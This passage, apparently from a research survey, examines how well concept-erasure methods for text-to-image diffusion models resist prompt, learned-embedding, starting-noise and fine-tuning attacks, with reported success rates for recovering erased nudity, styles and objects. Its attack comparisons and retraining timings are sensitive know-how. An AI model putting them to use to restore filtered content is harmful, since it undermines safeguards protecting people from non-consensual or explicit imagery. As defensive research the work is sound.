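Miksa and colleagues also give a low figure for CCE against STEREO, 4.21%, but they report the same 4.21% for the prompt attack. The difference between 4.21% and 30.99% is too large to ignore. Their table follows STEREO's experimental setup, and its FID and CLIP score for STEREO match those that Yin and colleagues took from the original paper, so the whole row probably comes from Srivatsan and colleagues' own tests. Yin and colleagues' figures are better evidence on prompts because they ran the prompt attack themselves. They were promoting a competing method, but they also published the CCE result in which STEREO beats theirs by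 more than 54 percentage points.

In both papers, STEREO stops CCE about 95% of the time. Lu and colleagues report a similar result for objects and styles, where CCE succeeded 6.3% of the time. This is strong evidence that STEREO blocks the embeddings that textual inversion tends to find. Other edits to the denoiser do much worse against the same attack. Miksa and colleagues found that CCE recovered nudity from ESD in 86.31% of attempts, from UCE in 70.52% and from RECE in 46.31%.

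### How many words make up a concept?

STEREO succeeds with a short list of saved words, even though an attack can choose from infinitely many. To investigate why, *SuMa* (Nguyen, Tran and Pham, 2025) compared the angles between learned words using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

They first ran textual inversion on the original model and saved the word at many points during the run. These words had similarities of 0.6 to 1.0 to one another. Erasing one with a method called Concept Ablation also erased the rest. They then attacked the edited model and found a new word that brought the concept back. Its similarity to the earlier words was only 0.3 to 0.4.

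Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a concept corresponds to a subspace, a set of directions, and that an edit has to cover all of them. To measure coverage, they repeated the attack and the erasure several times. For each new word $x$, they measured the cosine similarity between $x$ and $Px$, the closest point in the subspace spanned by the earlier words. The average exceeded 0.6 with three earlier words. Random directions in 768 dimensions would average about $\sqrt{3/768}\approx 0.06$, so the new words overlapped strongly with the earlier ones.

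When STEREO's second stage used three saved words, the CCE attack succeeded in 3.21% of attempts and UnlearnDiffAtk in 1.52%. With only two saved words, CCE succeeded in 85.32%.

These results explain why repeated attacks help, but they don't show that three words cover a concept completely. Words with a similarity of at least 0.6 disappeared and words at 0.3 to 0.4 survived, so the exact threshold is unknown. All the words came from the same kind of search, so they show only how much variety textual inversion produces, and a different attack may favour other directions. The denoiser also isn't linear, so training it to avoid three words doesn't force it to avoid every combination of them.

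Their method, SuMa, uses the same repeated attacks but a different edit. Each attack supplies two words. The word from the end of the search evokes the concept, and the word from an early point tends to mean something more general. For "Grumpy Cat", the early word may just mean a cat. The encoder processes both words, and the cross-attention matrices turn the results into two subspaces for each layer. SuMa then trains those matrices to map the concept's subspace onto the general one.

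SuMa therefore searches over word embeddings, as STEREO does, and it edits only the cross-attention keys and values. Its success against CCE would show that a cross-attention edit can be more robust than UCE if it is trained on enough of the words found by the search. Nguyen and colleagues report a success rate comparable to STEREO's for narrow concepts such as a character or a dog breed. However, the layers outside cross-attention are unchanged, and an attacker who supplies the conditioning can try inputs that none of the learned words produce.

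### What a guarantee would require

A list of failed attacks gives a low value of $h'$ at the points those attacks tried. To say something about the points in between, we need to know how quickly $h'$ can change. Suppose it can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and every conditioning in some region is within a distance $r$ of a tested point. If $h'$ is at most $\delta$ at each tested point, then throughout the region

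$$h'(z)\le\delta+Lr.$$

A finite set of tests could therefore certify a bounded region in principle, but the number of tests needed is far too large to run. Dividing the range of each of the 768 numbers in a single word embedding into two halves gives $2^{768}$ cells, a figure with 232 digits. For the full conditioning, the number of cells has about 17,800 digits. Two halves would still be far too coarse, and nobody has a useful value of $L$ for a denoiser that runs dozens of times. The tests would also guarantee nothing outside the bounded region.

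Interval arithmetic can bound a function's values over a whole region without testing each point. BARRIER, the method of Miksa and colleagues, applies it to individual layers. Suppose an edit changes one output of a layer by $0.1a_1-0.2a_2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ describe the layer's input. If $a_1$ lies between 1 and 2 and $a_2$ between 0 and 1, calculating the change at two corners of this region shows that it must lie between $-0.1$ and $0.2$ for every input in the region.

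BARRIER first runs the model on examples of the concept and finds the main directions in which the layer's inputs vary. In these directions, it draws a box around most of the examples and places protected boxes on either side. The edit can act freely inside the central box. For every input $a$ in a protected box, a theorem limits the change that the edit $\Delta W$ causes along these directions:

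$$\|\Delta W a\|^2\le\|\ell\|^2+\|u\|^2,$$

where $\ell$ and $u$ list the smallest and largest possible change in each output. Training keeps the right-hand side small while a separate loss erases the concept.

This bound holds over a continuous region, but it protects what should stay and doesn't show that the concept has gone. In their ethics statement, Miksa and colleagues disclaim any guarantee about the "completeness, or effectiveness" of the removal. The evidence for BARRIER's robustness is experimental. BARRIER doesn't train against any attack, and CCE, a word-embedding attack, recovered nudity in 13.68% of attempts, the lowest rate among the compared methods that didn't use adversarial training. UnlearnDiffAtk, a prompt attack, reached 37.89%, so the prompt attack again did better than the word-embedding attack.

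Certifying erasure with such a bound would require tracking a region of conditionings through every layer and every denoising step to the finished image. Miksa and colleagues avoid passing their boxes from layer to layer because the bounds loosen each time. After dozens of steps, the bounds would probably allow almost any image. The certificate would also need a mathematical definition of the concept. For nudity, the only available definition is the output of a detector such as NudeNet, so even a perfect proof would still be subject to the detector's mistakes.

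None of these robust edits comes with a bound on $\sup_z h'(z)$, and their tests reach different parts of the space:

| Defence | What it changes | Search used in training | Attacks in the reported tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | U-Net | Conditioning near the concept's name | Prompts; CCE in a later paper |
| STEREO | U-Net | Word embeddings | Prompts and word embeddings |
| SuMa | Cross-attention keys and values | Word embeddings | Prompts and word embeddings |
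| BARRIER | Selected layers | None | Prompts and word embeddings |

The tests of STEREO, SuMa and BARRIER use only embeddings that the text encoder can output. They are good evidence about users who type prompts or load learned words, but they give only a lower limit on the risk from someone who supplies the conditioning directly.

### Does robustness have to damage other concepts?

Lu and colleagues' results suggest a trade-off, and a simple fact about linear layers shows where part of it comes from. Suppose an edit must leave a matrix's output unchanged for the vectors $r_1,\dots,r_m$. If the concept's vector is a combination of them, $c=\sum_i\beta_ir_i$, then

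$$W'c=\sum_i\beta_iW'r_i=\sum_i\beta_iWr_i=Wc.$$

An edit that exactly preserves a matrix's outputs for some descriptions can't change its output for a concept whose embedding is a linear combination of theirs. With 768 linearly independent descriptions to preserve, every 768-dimensional embedding is such a combination, so the matrix can't change. Methods such as UCE have to let some outputs change slightly. A concept that shares most of its features with others is therefore hard to remove from a single layer without affecting them.

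BARRIER's analysis reaches a similar conclusion for regions. Its bound is tight in directions where the concept's examples lie far from everything else. Where the two overlap, the protected boxes become thin and the bound permits larger changes to ordinary images. Miksa and colleagues accept that effective erasure then requires some degradation. In their experiments on FLUX.1-dev, BARRIER cut the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected from 605 to 171. The images still matched their captions, with the CLIP score almost unchanged at 30.84 against 30.87, but they looked different as a group, and FID rose from 21.32 to 31.11.

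Neither argument proves that the losses in today's methods are unavoidable. A denoiser has many layers with nonlinear steps between them, so an edit across many layers could separate concepts that overlap in any one layer. The losses from extra robustness also vary greatly between concepts. Compared with ESD models that had already erased the same concept, RACE raised FID only from 19.16 to 20.65 for Van Gogh, but from 18.88 to 25.16 for nudity. When the erased object was a parachute, recognition of other objects fell from 57% with ESD to 41% with RACE, but when it was a church, recognition fell only from 57% to 53%.

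Adding a penalty on weight changes to RACE recovered only about an eighth of the lost image quality and removed almost half of the robustness that RACE had added to ESD. FID for nudity improved from 25.16 to 24.42, but UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate rose from 47% to 62%.

The choice of substitute looks more promising. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of STEREO's damage to pushing the concept away from its old meaning, which can shift unrelated concepts too. SuMa instead moves the concept to a close neighbour, so that a garbage truck becomes a semi-trailer truck. The early word from the same search is nearer to the concept than the ordinary word for a neighbouring idea. The distances were 0.64 and 1.23 for the robot R2D2, and 1.05 and 1.28 for a garbage truck. A shorter move needs a smaller change to the weights. According to Nguyen and colleagues, SuMa keeps FID and CLIP scores close to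 those of methods not designed to resist attacks, while STEREO's FID is nearly double.

A close neighbour isn't always an acceptable result, however. Someone who wants to erase a copyrighted robot may be content with a generic one, but the nearest neighbours of a nude image may still be sexual. SuMa is intended for narrow concepts and leaves nudity to other methods.

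## Whether a recovered image proves the concept was kept

When an attack brings an erased concept back, researchers often conclude that the edited denoiser still contains it. Pham and colleagues draw this conclusion from word-embedding attacks, and *TINA* draws it from a search over the starting noise. But an attacker usually starts with example images and adjusts hundreds or thousands of numbers until the model produces something similar, so those numbers may supply some of the concept. Zhang and colleagues, who developed AdvUnlearn, raise this objection to textual inversion.

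The dispute affects what counts as a successful erasure. If an unrestricted input can supply any concept, the same attack would work on a model that had never seen the concept, so no defence could pass the test. Pham and colleagues point out that even filtering the training data might then fail to prevent harmful images.

A search over the starting noise has much more room to put the image itself into the input than a search for one new word does. A word embedding has 768 numbers, which take up about 1.5 kilobytes at the usual precision, and it has to work from any random starting noise. The starting latent has 16,384 numbers, as many as the finished latent that the decoder turns into the whole picture.

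### What a learned word can add

The main evidence on how much a learned word can add comes from two experiments that Pham and colleagues ran on unfamiliar concepts. In the first, they searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images used to train Stable Diffusion, for pictures resembling each of four film characters. They found many of Sonic and Miles Morales, few of Gwen Stacy and none of Spider-Man 2099, whose film came out after the dataset. Textual inversion reproduced Sonic and Miles Morales much better than the other two.

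In the second experiment, two small models were trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but zeros were withheld from one of them. Textual inversion produced worse zeros with that model than with the other. This is the better control because the target is the same in both models, whereas one film character may be harder to draw than another.

Both results consist of example pictures without success rates, so we can't compare them with the 57.9% that the attack achieved on erased objects. Neither experiment included an erased model. The training data also contained concepts similar to the missing ones. A model trained on images of the ordinary Spider-Man has already learned most of the costume, and one trained on sixes, eights and nines has had examples of closed loops.

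Textual inversion may therefore still be able to assemble an unfamiliar concept from familiar parts. This limits how far the experiments apply to nudity, because a denoiser that can draw faces, arms and swimwear already has many of the parts. The experiments also provide little evidence about attacks on the conditioning or the starting noise, which can vary many more numbers than textual inversion can.

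Some of the attack's failures also suggest that a recovered image depends on knowledge the model kept. When Pham and colleagues attacked models edited with Forget-Me-Not, another erasure method, a classifier recognised none of 500 images as a church and none of 500 as an English springer spaniel. If the attack's vector could supply any concept by itself, it should have worked there too. However, they note that models on which the attack failed can also produce poor images for unrelated prompts, so it may have failed because the erasure damaged the models more generally.

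They also found that word embeddings learned on erased models produce the concept in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. They take this to mean that the edit moved the concept to a different embedding instead of removing it. The result shows that the two denoisers respond to the vector similarly, but a vector that described Van Gogh's style feature by feature would also produce the style in both.

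Pham and colleagues' tests in new scenes are more persuasive. Judged by CLIP scores, erased models could place a recovered concept in different settings about as well as the original model could. Copying the example images can't easily explain this. For word-embedding attacks, the evidence suggests that the denoiser supplies most of the concept, though we can't tell from it how much.

### Giving the model part of a picture

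Lu and colleagues tried three tests that don't search for an input. In inpainting, they covered the centre of a picture of the concept and had the erased model fill the gap. In diffusion completion, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model ran the rest. In the third, they added extra random noise during generation. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the concept.

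| Model | Inpainting | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 77.7% | 78.0% | 78.0% | Not reported |
| UCE | 69.1% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 69.1% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| RECE | 68.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% |
| ESD-u | 68.5% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% |
| STEREO | 63.8% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
| Task Vector | 66.8% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
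| Gradient ascent | 61.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

The inpainting figures may look worse than they are because the classifier judged the whole image and the mask covered only about a fifth of it. A parachute, for example, is still recognizable with its middle missing. Gradient ascent scored 61.7% on inpainting even though textual inversion almost never worked against it, so much of that score probably comes from the visible part of the picture. Scoring the same images with a blank square in the middle would show how much.

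Lu and colleagues also calculated a CLIP score for the filled area alone. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, Task Vector 25.9 and STEREO 22.7. They show that Task Vector could still fill in recognisable parts of *The Starry Night*, which they take as a sign of remaining knowledge. But a model may continue brushstrokes across a gap without knowing the artist. The scores are also hard to interpret, because gradient ascent scored 24.3 on CLIP when prompted with the concept's plain name, even though the classifier recognised the concept in almost none of its images.

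Diffusion completion gives the erased model a less obvious hint. The original model, which can still generate the concept, runs the first five steps. The latent is still very noisy at that point, but the picture's layout has begun to form, so some of the recovered concept comes from outside the erased model. When the original model ran five more steps, recognition rose from 42.7% to 62.1% for UCE and from 3.2% to 21.2% for STEREO.

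The partial image can't be sufficient by itself, because the gradient ascent model produced almost nothing recognisable from the same kind of start. UCE's 42.7% is therefore reasonable evidence that its denoiser kept some ability to draw the concept. However, gradient ascent also damaged unrelated concepts more than any other method tested. We would need to see how well that model completes partial images of other things to know whether it lost this concept in particular.

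The third test supplies no picture, only a prompt and random noise, so any concept that appears must come from the model. But Lu and colleagues made 24 images for each prompt and kept the one with the highest CLIP score for the concept. For ESD-x, recognition rose from 3.6% with ordinary generation to 30.7%. If every image had an independent 3.6% chance of showing the concept, 24 attempts would produce it at least once about 59% of the time:

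$$1-(1-0.036)^{24}\approx 0.59.$$

Repetition alone could therefore explain the increase. In a comparison of samplers, an ordinary random sampler reached 20.4% for ESD-x, about ten points below the added-noise version. The comparison is fair only if both samplers had 24 attempts, which is unclear from the description.

Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that added noise gives the erased concept a probability above zero of appearing. They assume that the edited model still has a trace of the concept, so the proof can't show whether one remains. A probability above zero would also be weak evidence, because the concept could appear too rarely for anyone to see it.

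### Why a matching starting noise proves little

*TINA* left the prompt empty and searched for a starting noise that would reproduce a supplied picture. This recovered nudity in 71% to 98% of attempts across eight defences. *TINA* concludes that the defences hide visual knowledge without removing it.

The mathematics of generation gives a reason for caution. When a sampler adds no noise of its own, its steps approximate a differential equation,

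$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f_\theta(x,t),$$

where $x$ is the latent and the denoiser determines $f_\theta$. For any sufficiently smooth denoiser, the equation also runs backwards, so every finished latent has exactly one starting latent. This holds even for a denoiser that has never seen a church. A starting noise that leads to a particular picture of a church is therefore no proof that the model knows what churches look like.

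Real samplers take a limited number of steps, so their reconstructions contain errors and some attempts fail. The failures may be more informative than the successes. For Van Gogh's style and STEREO, *TINA* reports success in only 44% of attempts. The failed images kept the target's composition but lost its brushwork and colours. Perhaps the noise can supply the layout while the denoiser has to supply the style. But less thorough searches also blur fine detail, so the missing brushwork may be a reconstruction error.

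Reconstructing a picture is also a different task from generating a new one. Someone who runs this attack already has the image. A stronger demonstration would produce new images of the concept, such as a different church from a different angle, without a separate search for each. Learned words have passed this kind of test, since they work from new random starts and in new scenes.

### Using likelihood to look for memory

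In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) try to separate memory from reconstruction by asking whether the model might plausibly draw the recovered starting noise at random. They use "seed" to mean the noise itself, rather than the number that selects it. They argue that a model with a concept erased shouldn't have a likely seed that produces a good image of that concept. Their definition of memory includes anything the model can generate, whether the image was in its training data or combines other things it has learned.

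For a seed $s$ with $k=16{,}384$ numbers, the negative log-likelihood is

$$-\log p(s)=\frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi)+\frac{1}{2}\|s\|^2.$$

Random seeds average about 23,250 on this scale, with a standard deviation of about 90. A seed with a much higher value would almost never occur by chance. If an erased model could produce an image of a church only from such seeds, users would be unlikely to see that image.

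Rusanovsky and colleagues recover seeds for pictures of the erased concept, $E$, and for a reference set of ordinary photographs without it, $R$. They compare the two using

$$d(E,R)=\frac{\text{EMD}(L_E,L_N)}{\text{EMD}(L_R,L_N)}.$$

Here $L_E$ and $L_R$ are the distributions of negative log-likelihood for the two sets of recovered seeds, and $L_N$ is the distribution for random seeds. Earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how much one distribution must shift to match another. A ratio near 1 means seeds for the erased concept look about as ordinary as seeds for the reference photographs. A large ratio would suggest that the edit had moved the concept to unlikely seeds.

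In tests of nine erasure methods on up to six concepts, none of the ratios was large. For nudity, the ratio was 1.45 with ESD, 1.39 with AdvUnlearn and 1.37 with the unedited model. For churches, the ratios were 2.00, 2.02 and 2.06, in the same order. All the models reproduced the pictures well, and a detector found nudity in every reconstruction.

AdvUnlearn should score much like the unedited model because it keeps the original denoiser. ESD also scores much like the unedited model, which is more surprising because ESD changes the denoiser. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that these methods didn't truly erase the concepts. But the ratio may barely depend on what a denoiser has learned about a concept. The unedited model can draw both parachutes and tench, yet it scored 2.17 for parachutes and 0.52 for tench, so the ratio must depend on other features of the pictures.

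#### Why a likely seed may still be misleading

The likelihood formula depends only on the seed's length, $\|s\|$. If we sorted the numbers in a random seed from smallest to largest, the seed would look nothing like random noise, but its likelihood would stay the same. So a seed can have an ordinary likelihood and still carry a faint pattern from the target image.

Another experiment by Rusanovsky and colleagues gives a hint of such a pattern. They searched for many seeds that reproduce the same picture, starting each search from an unrelated photograph. For nudity, the average cosine distance between seeds in the unedited model was 0.79, or a similarity of 0.21. Two independent random seeds of this size would almost always have a similarity within 0.03 of zero. The recovered seeds therefore have something in common, which might be information about the picture or a general trace that the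 search leaves in every seed.

A likely seed also doesn't imply a likely image. For the reversible process above, the probability density of a finished latent $x$ follows

$$\log p(x)=\log p(s)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The likelihood test leaves out the second term, which accounts for how the process stretches or compresses the space of seeds. Suppose only one seed in a billion leads to a church, but those seeds have ordinary lengths. A search could find one, and the test would give it a normal likelihood, even though a user would probably never see a church.

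At least some unusual images require unlikely seeds, so the method can detect them. Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and looked for a seed that would reproduce the result. The seed they found had a negative log-likelihood of 23,890, about seven standard deviations above the average for random seeds, compared with 23,050 for the intact church. The model reproduced the shuffled image poorly. However, a shuffled picture is unnatural, so this test doesn't show whether the method would detect a normal photograph of something the model has never learned.

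### Comparing prompts, learned words and recovered noise

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested different kinds of input on the same models. They erased the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of everyday subjects such as aeroplanes, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They did this with three methods, ESD, UCE and Receler, the last of which trains against adversarial prompts. They then used an object detector to measure how often the erased class appeared.

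With plain prompts, the class appeared in 96.1% of images from the unedited model, 26.5% from ESD, 18.5% from UCE and 15.0% from Receler. Adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell raised the rate to 66.7% for ESD and 36.9% for UCE, but left Receler at 14.8%. Weng and colleagues also used the erased model to recover the starting noise from a picture, then generated images from that noise with an empty prompt. The rate then exceeded 90% for the methods without adversarial training.

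The benchmark uses the same classes and detector throughout, so it is good evidence that resistance to prompts doesn't carry over to recovered noise. It is weaker evidence about where the recovered concept comes from. Weng and colleagues infer that current methods disrupt the link between text and images instead of fully erasing concepts. But they also write that noise recovered from a picture "inherently preserves concept-related information". If so, part of each successful recovery may come from the picture the attacker supplied.

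The proposed defence, IRECE, supports this second explanation. It works during generation and needs no retraining. It uses the original model's attention maps to find the part of the latent that corresponds to the concept, replaces that part with fresh random noise, and lets the erased model continue. This reduced the concept's appearance by up to 40% in the hardest test with recovered noise, so the replaced part probably helped to produce the concept. The concept often remained, though, so the result doesn't show that the latent supplied all of it.

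### When ordinary random noise is enough

An erased concept can also return without any search or supplied picture. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* that, in some edited models, the same prompt gives a safe image from one random start and a forbidden one from another. In one test, nearly 1,000 of 4,000 images still contained the erased concept. Even among prompts that had produced a safe image in the usual test, changing only the random start brought the concept back in up to 55% of images.

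A single test image can easily miss a concept that the edited denoiser can still produce. If the denoiser shows the concept 30% of the time, one image will look safe 70% of the time. Komaei Koma and colleagues call this problem "probabilistic forgetting" and attribute it to how erasure methods choose their training noise. Most random starting noise doesn't produce the concept, so many training steps do little to remove it.

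Their solution gives more weight to the starts that still cause trouble. For a starting noise $s$ and a prompt $c$, let $A_\theta(s,c)$ be a classifier's confidence that the resulting image contains the concept. The method aims to train on the distribution

$$U_\theta(s\mid c)\propto \mathcal N(s;0,I)\,A_\theta(s,c),$$

where $\mathcal N(s;0,I)$ is the usual distribution of random noise. Sampling from $U_\theta$ directly would be too difficult, so the method draws a batch of ordinary noise and weights each example by its score divided by the batch average. If four examples score 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, for instance, their weights are 3.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. Almost all the training signal then comes from the first example.

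Adding this training to four existing erasure methods reduced the return of nudity under new random starts by an average of 67.2%. Komaei Koma and colleagues also report that attacks succeeded less often. However, the training lowers an average probability, so some harmful starts may remain.

Ordinary random noise contains no information about nudity or churches, and the prompt can only name or describe them. An image of either generated this way is much clearer evidence that the model kept the concept than an image reconstructed from carefully chosen noise. The test is less useful for defences such as STEREO, which produced none of the erased concepts from their plain names in Lu and colleagues' tests. For those defences, we still have to decide what a successful search means.

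### The control that could settle the question

A direct control would compare an erased model with one that never learned the concept. Researchers would train two models with the same design and data, except that the second model's data would contain no images of the concept. They would then erase the concept from the first model and run the same search on both, with the same example images and computing time.

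An attack success rate needs a baseline from a model trained without the concept. Suppose, using invented figures, that the search produces churches in 60% of images from the erased model and 10% from the model trained without them. Most of the success would then depend on something left over from training. If the rates were 60% and 58%, they would reveal little about whether the erasure had worked.

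The researchers would also have to test both models on another concept they had both learned. Otherwise, a low rate could mean that erasure had damaged the model's general ability to respond to the search. For attacks on the starting noise, they should count new images of the concept separately from copies of the supplied picture.

Pham and colleagues' digit experiment is the closest to this design, but it compares two unedited models and uses tiny images. None of the studies discussed here reports the full comparison on a large text-to-image model. *TINA* could have included a simpler check. PixArt, a model with a transformer denoiser, couldn't generate a tench, so *TINA* used parachutes for its erasure test instead. Searching for a tench in the unedited model would have shown whether the attack can recover something the model couldn't draw from a prompt.

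Existing models trained on filtered data aren't a clean substitute. Stable Diffusion 2.0, for example, can still produce nudity. A narrow concept, such as a film character created after the training data was collected, would be easier to exclude, although the data would still contain similar characters.

Training is the main expense, and using a small text-to-image model could make the comparison affordable. Withholding several objects from the training data, some with many similar objects left in it and some with few, would show how much an attack can build from parts the model learned from other objects.

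## Attackers who can retrain the model, and what that means for open releases

An attacker who can feed the denoiser their own embeddings usually has the model's files and can also retrain the model. This attacker only needs the retrained model to draw the erased concept, whether the concept was merely hidden or has to be learned again. This leads to a third position on where the defence belongs: an open release needs erasure inside the denoiser, because anyone can bypass a hardened encoder, but even perfect erasure holds only while the weights stay the same.

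Let $\theta'$ be the parameters of the erased denoiser, and let $\mathcal R_b(\theta')$ be all the parameters an attacker can reach from them with a budget $b$ of computing time and example images. The attacker's best chance of producing the concept is then

$$\sup_{\theta''\in\mathcal R_b(\theta')}\;\sup_z\;h_{\theta''}(z).$$

Robust edits such as STEREO are meant to lower this quantity for a budget of zero. No defence can keep it low for every budget, because the original model learned the concept through ordinary training, which reportedly took 150,000 GPU-hours. In principle, then, a defence could force an attacker to use anywhere from zero to roughly that many GPU-hours.

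### Retraining on the erased concept

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) used ESD and UCE to erase ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then retrained the erased models in two ways. One reversed the direction of ESD's training, so that the model responded more strongly to the erased object's name. The other used DreamBooth, a popular way to teach a model a new subject from a few pictures. An image classifier recognised the objects in 74.88% of the unedited model's images.

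| Erasure method | After erasure | After reversed ESD training | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.48% | 76.68% | 46.98% |
| UCE | 11.24% | 48.80% | 58.25% |

Reversed training undid ESD completely in about six minutes on one consumer graphics card, and DreamBooth took about four, which is less than a millionth of the original training time. However, Liu and Zhang measured these times for restoring the model's ability to draw cassette players, which even the unedited model drew recognisably in only 6.75% of images.

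Some of the results behind the averages are also odd. UCE had barely erased golf balls, which the classifier still recognised in 68.5% of images. DreamBooth then reduced this to 15.0%, so training on examples can make a model worse at drawing the subject. Liu and Zhang also tested five painters' styles, but some similarity scores after DreamBooth were several times the unedited model's, so they are hard to interpret as recovery.

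Liu and Zhang conclude that erasure leaves the concept dormant in the model. The DreamBooth results can't show this, because DreamBooth is designed to teach a model subjects it has never seen. The reversed training is better evidence if its signal comes from the erased model, but the paper is unclear on this. If the signal came from the original model, the attack copied the concept back from a model that still had it. The attack succeeds in either case, because the retrained model draws the object again.

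In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) restored erased content using only a few example images and about 15 minutes of training. Their method, MemoRa, leaves the denoiser's original weights unchanged and trains a LoRA adapter alongside them. They tested it on nine erasure methods, using prompts for which the unedited model always produced nudity. The table gives the success rates for five of the nine, with ordinary prompts and with the UnlearnDiffAtk prompt attack.

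| Erasure method | Ordinary prompts, before retraining | Ordinary prompts, after | Prompt attack, before retraining | Prompt attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20.42% | 68.31% | 73.24% | 91.55% |
| UCE | 21.83% | 36.62% | 79.58% | 80.28% |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.7% | 24.65% | 21.83% | 61.97% |
| SalUn | 1.41% | 9.15% | 18.31% | 54.93% |
| EraseDiff | 0.00% | 7.00% | 2.10% | 47.18% |

SalUn and EraseDiff resisted the retraining well when tested with ordinary prompts. But the retraining made the prompt attack three times as successful against SalUn and more than twenty times as successful against EraseDiff. Tests that use each attack separately can therefore underestimate an attacker who combines them. Scissorhands, another of the nine methods, still produced no nudity from ordinary prompts after retraining, but its FID was 117.79, so it had also lost much of its ability to generate other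 images.

Polowczyk and colleagues distinguish short-term forgetting, which a little training reverses, from long-term forgetting, in which new content has replaced the old. They put AdvUnlearn in the long-term group, but that can't be right for the denoiser. The scores before retraining match the version of AdvUnlearn that hardens only the text encoder, so the denoiser had forgotten nothing. The adapter recovered little because its conditioning came from the hardened encoder, whereas restoring the original encoder would bring back the whole model. A model may therefore resist one kind of retraining only because the attacker targeted the wrong component.

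One experiment suggests that the erased denoiser had kept part of the concept. Polowczyk and colleagues retrained an ESD model only on images of nude men, then counted exposed body parts in 100 images of women. In the most common category, the count rose from 39 to 158, the same as the unedited model's. Since the training images contained no women, the model must already have had most of the information it needed to generate nude women. The approach also worked on a much larger model, FLUX.1-dev, where ESD had reduced nudity to 53.85% of the unedited model's level and retraining raised it to 94.24%.

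### Concepts that return after harmless training

An erased concept can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned each model on subjects of the same kind as the erased ones. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained the model on pictures of other celebrities. These are the results for four of the methods on version 1.4, including MACE, which combines a direct edit to cross-attention with trained adapters.

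| Erasure method | Erased celebrities, before fine-tuning | Erased celebrities, after | Erased objects, before fine-tuning | Erased objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The erased concept sometimes appeared even when the prompt named something else. For example, one fine-tuned model drew a car, which had been erased, when asked for an aeroplane.

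UCE's stability is surprising because a single learned word undoes most of its edit. The two results would both be explained if UCE mainly redirects the concept's name. Harmless captions rarely contain that name, so training on them does little to restore the old connection, whereas a learned word bypasses the name altogether. On violence, hate and similar content, UCE's rate also changed little, from 64.9% to 67.0%, but UCE had erased little of that content before the retraining.

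The two versions of ESD show a similar reversal. ESD-u resisted word-embedding attacks much better than ESD-x in tests by Lu and colleagues, but erased concepts returned sooner with ESD-u when Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) fine-tuned both models for *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They fine-tuned each model in ten stages on up to 500 images of other subjects. Van Gogh's style returned at stage 6 with ESD-u and never with ESD-x. Golf balls returned at stage 1 with ESD-u and stage 4 with ESD-x. Aladawi and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning changes the same layers as ESD-u and so can reverse its edit directly. A developer who chooses a method for its resistance to unusual inputs may therefore choose one that is less stable under later training.

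Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, compared eleven methods after harmless fine-tuning on everyday photographs. They calculate a robustness score

$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in a harmfulness rate measured from 0 to 100. RECE scored 0.980 and UCE 0.942, while STEREO scored 0.383 and AdvUnlearn 0.159. Alam and colleagues describe low scores as a collapse of safety, but the formula gives 0.5 for no change, and 0.159 corresponds to a rise of only 1.7 percentage points. RECE's score means that its model became safer. The ranking is useful, but the scores exaggerate the size of the differences.

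How much of an erased concept returns after harmless training therefore ranges from almost none to almost all. This seems to depend on the concept, the erasure method and how closely the new images resemble what was erased. Erased celebrities returned after training on other celebrities, whose pictures are much closer to the erased content than everyday photographs are to violence or nudity.

#### A partial explanation

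Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a toy model in which a single matrix $W$ predicts the noise in an input $x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. They assume that erasure has set $W$ to zero in the directions that represent the concept, so $P_{\mathcal C}W=0$, where $P_{\mathcal C}$ is the projection onto those directions. They argue that some of the concept must return whenever the new training data overlap with those directions.

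Working out the gradient of the squared error under their assumptions gives

$$P_{\mathcal C}\nabla_W\mathcal L_t=-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_{\mathcal C}.$$

The right side doesn't depend on the training images, so any further training starts to change $W$ in the erased directions, even if the images have nothing in common with the concept. But this needn't bring the concept back. With $W$ at zero, the model has also stopped predicting the noise in those directions, and training may simply restore that ability. If the new images contain nothing there, the model predicts best by treating everything in those directions as noise and removing it. The toy model explains why erased weights are unlikely to stay as they were, but the evidence that a recognisable celebrity returns comes from the experiments.

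### Is it enough to make an attack more expensive?

Few security measures stop everyone, so defenders of erasure can reply that it succeeds if it makes misuse take more effort than most people will put in. Available measurements allow a rough comparison of the effort involved.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Reported effort | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the original encoder | A copy of that encoder | No search or training | Removes an encoder-only defence; does nothing against a denoiser edit |
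| Search for a prompt | The weights | 5.5 to 11.2 minutes per image | Works for the prompt it was made for, and sometimes for others |
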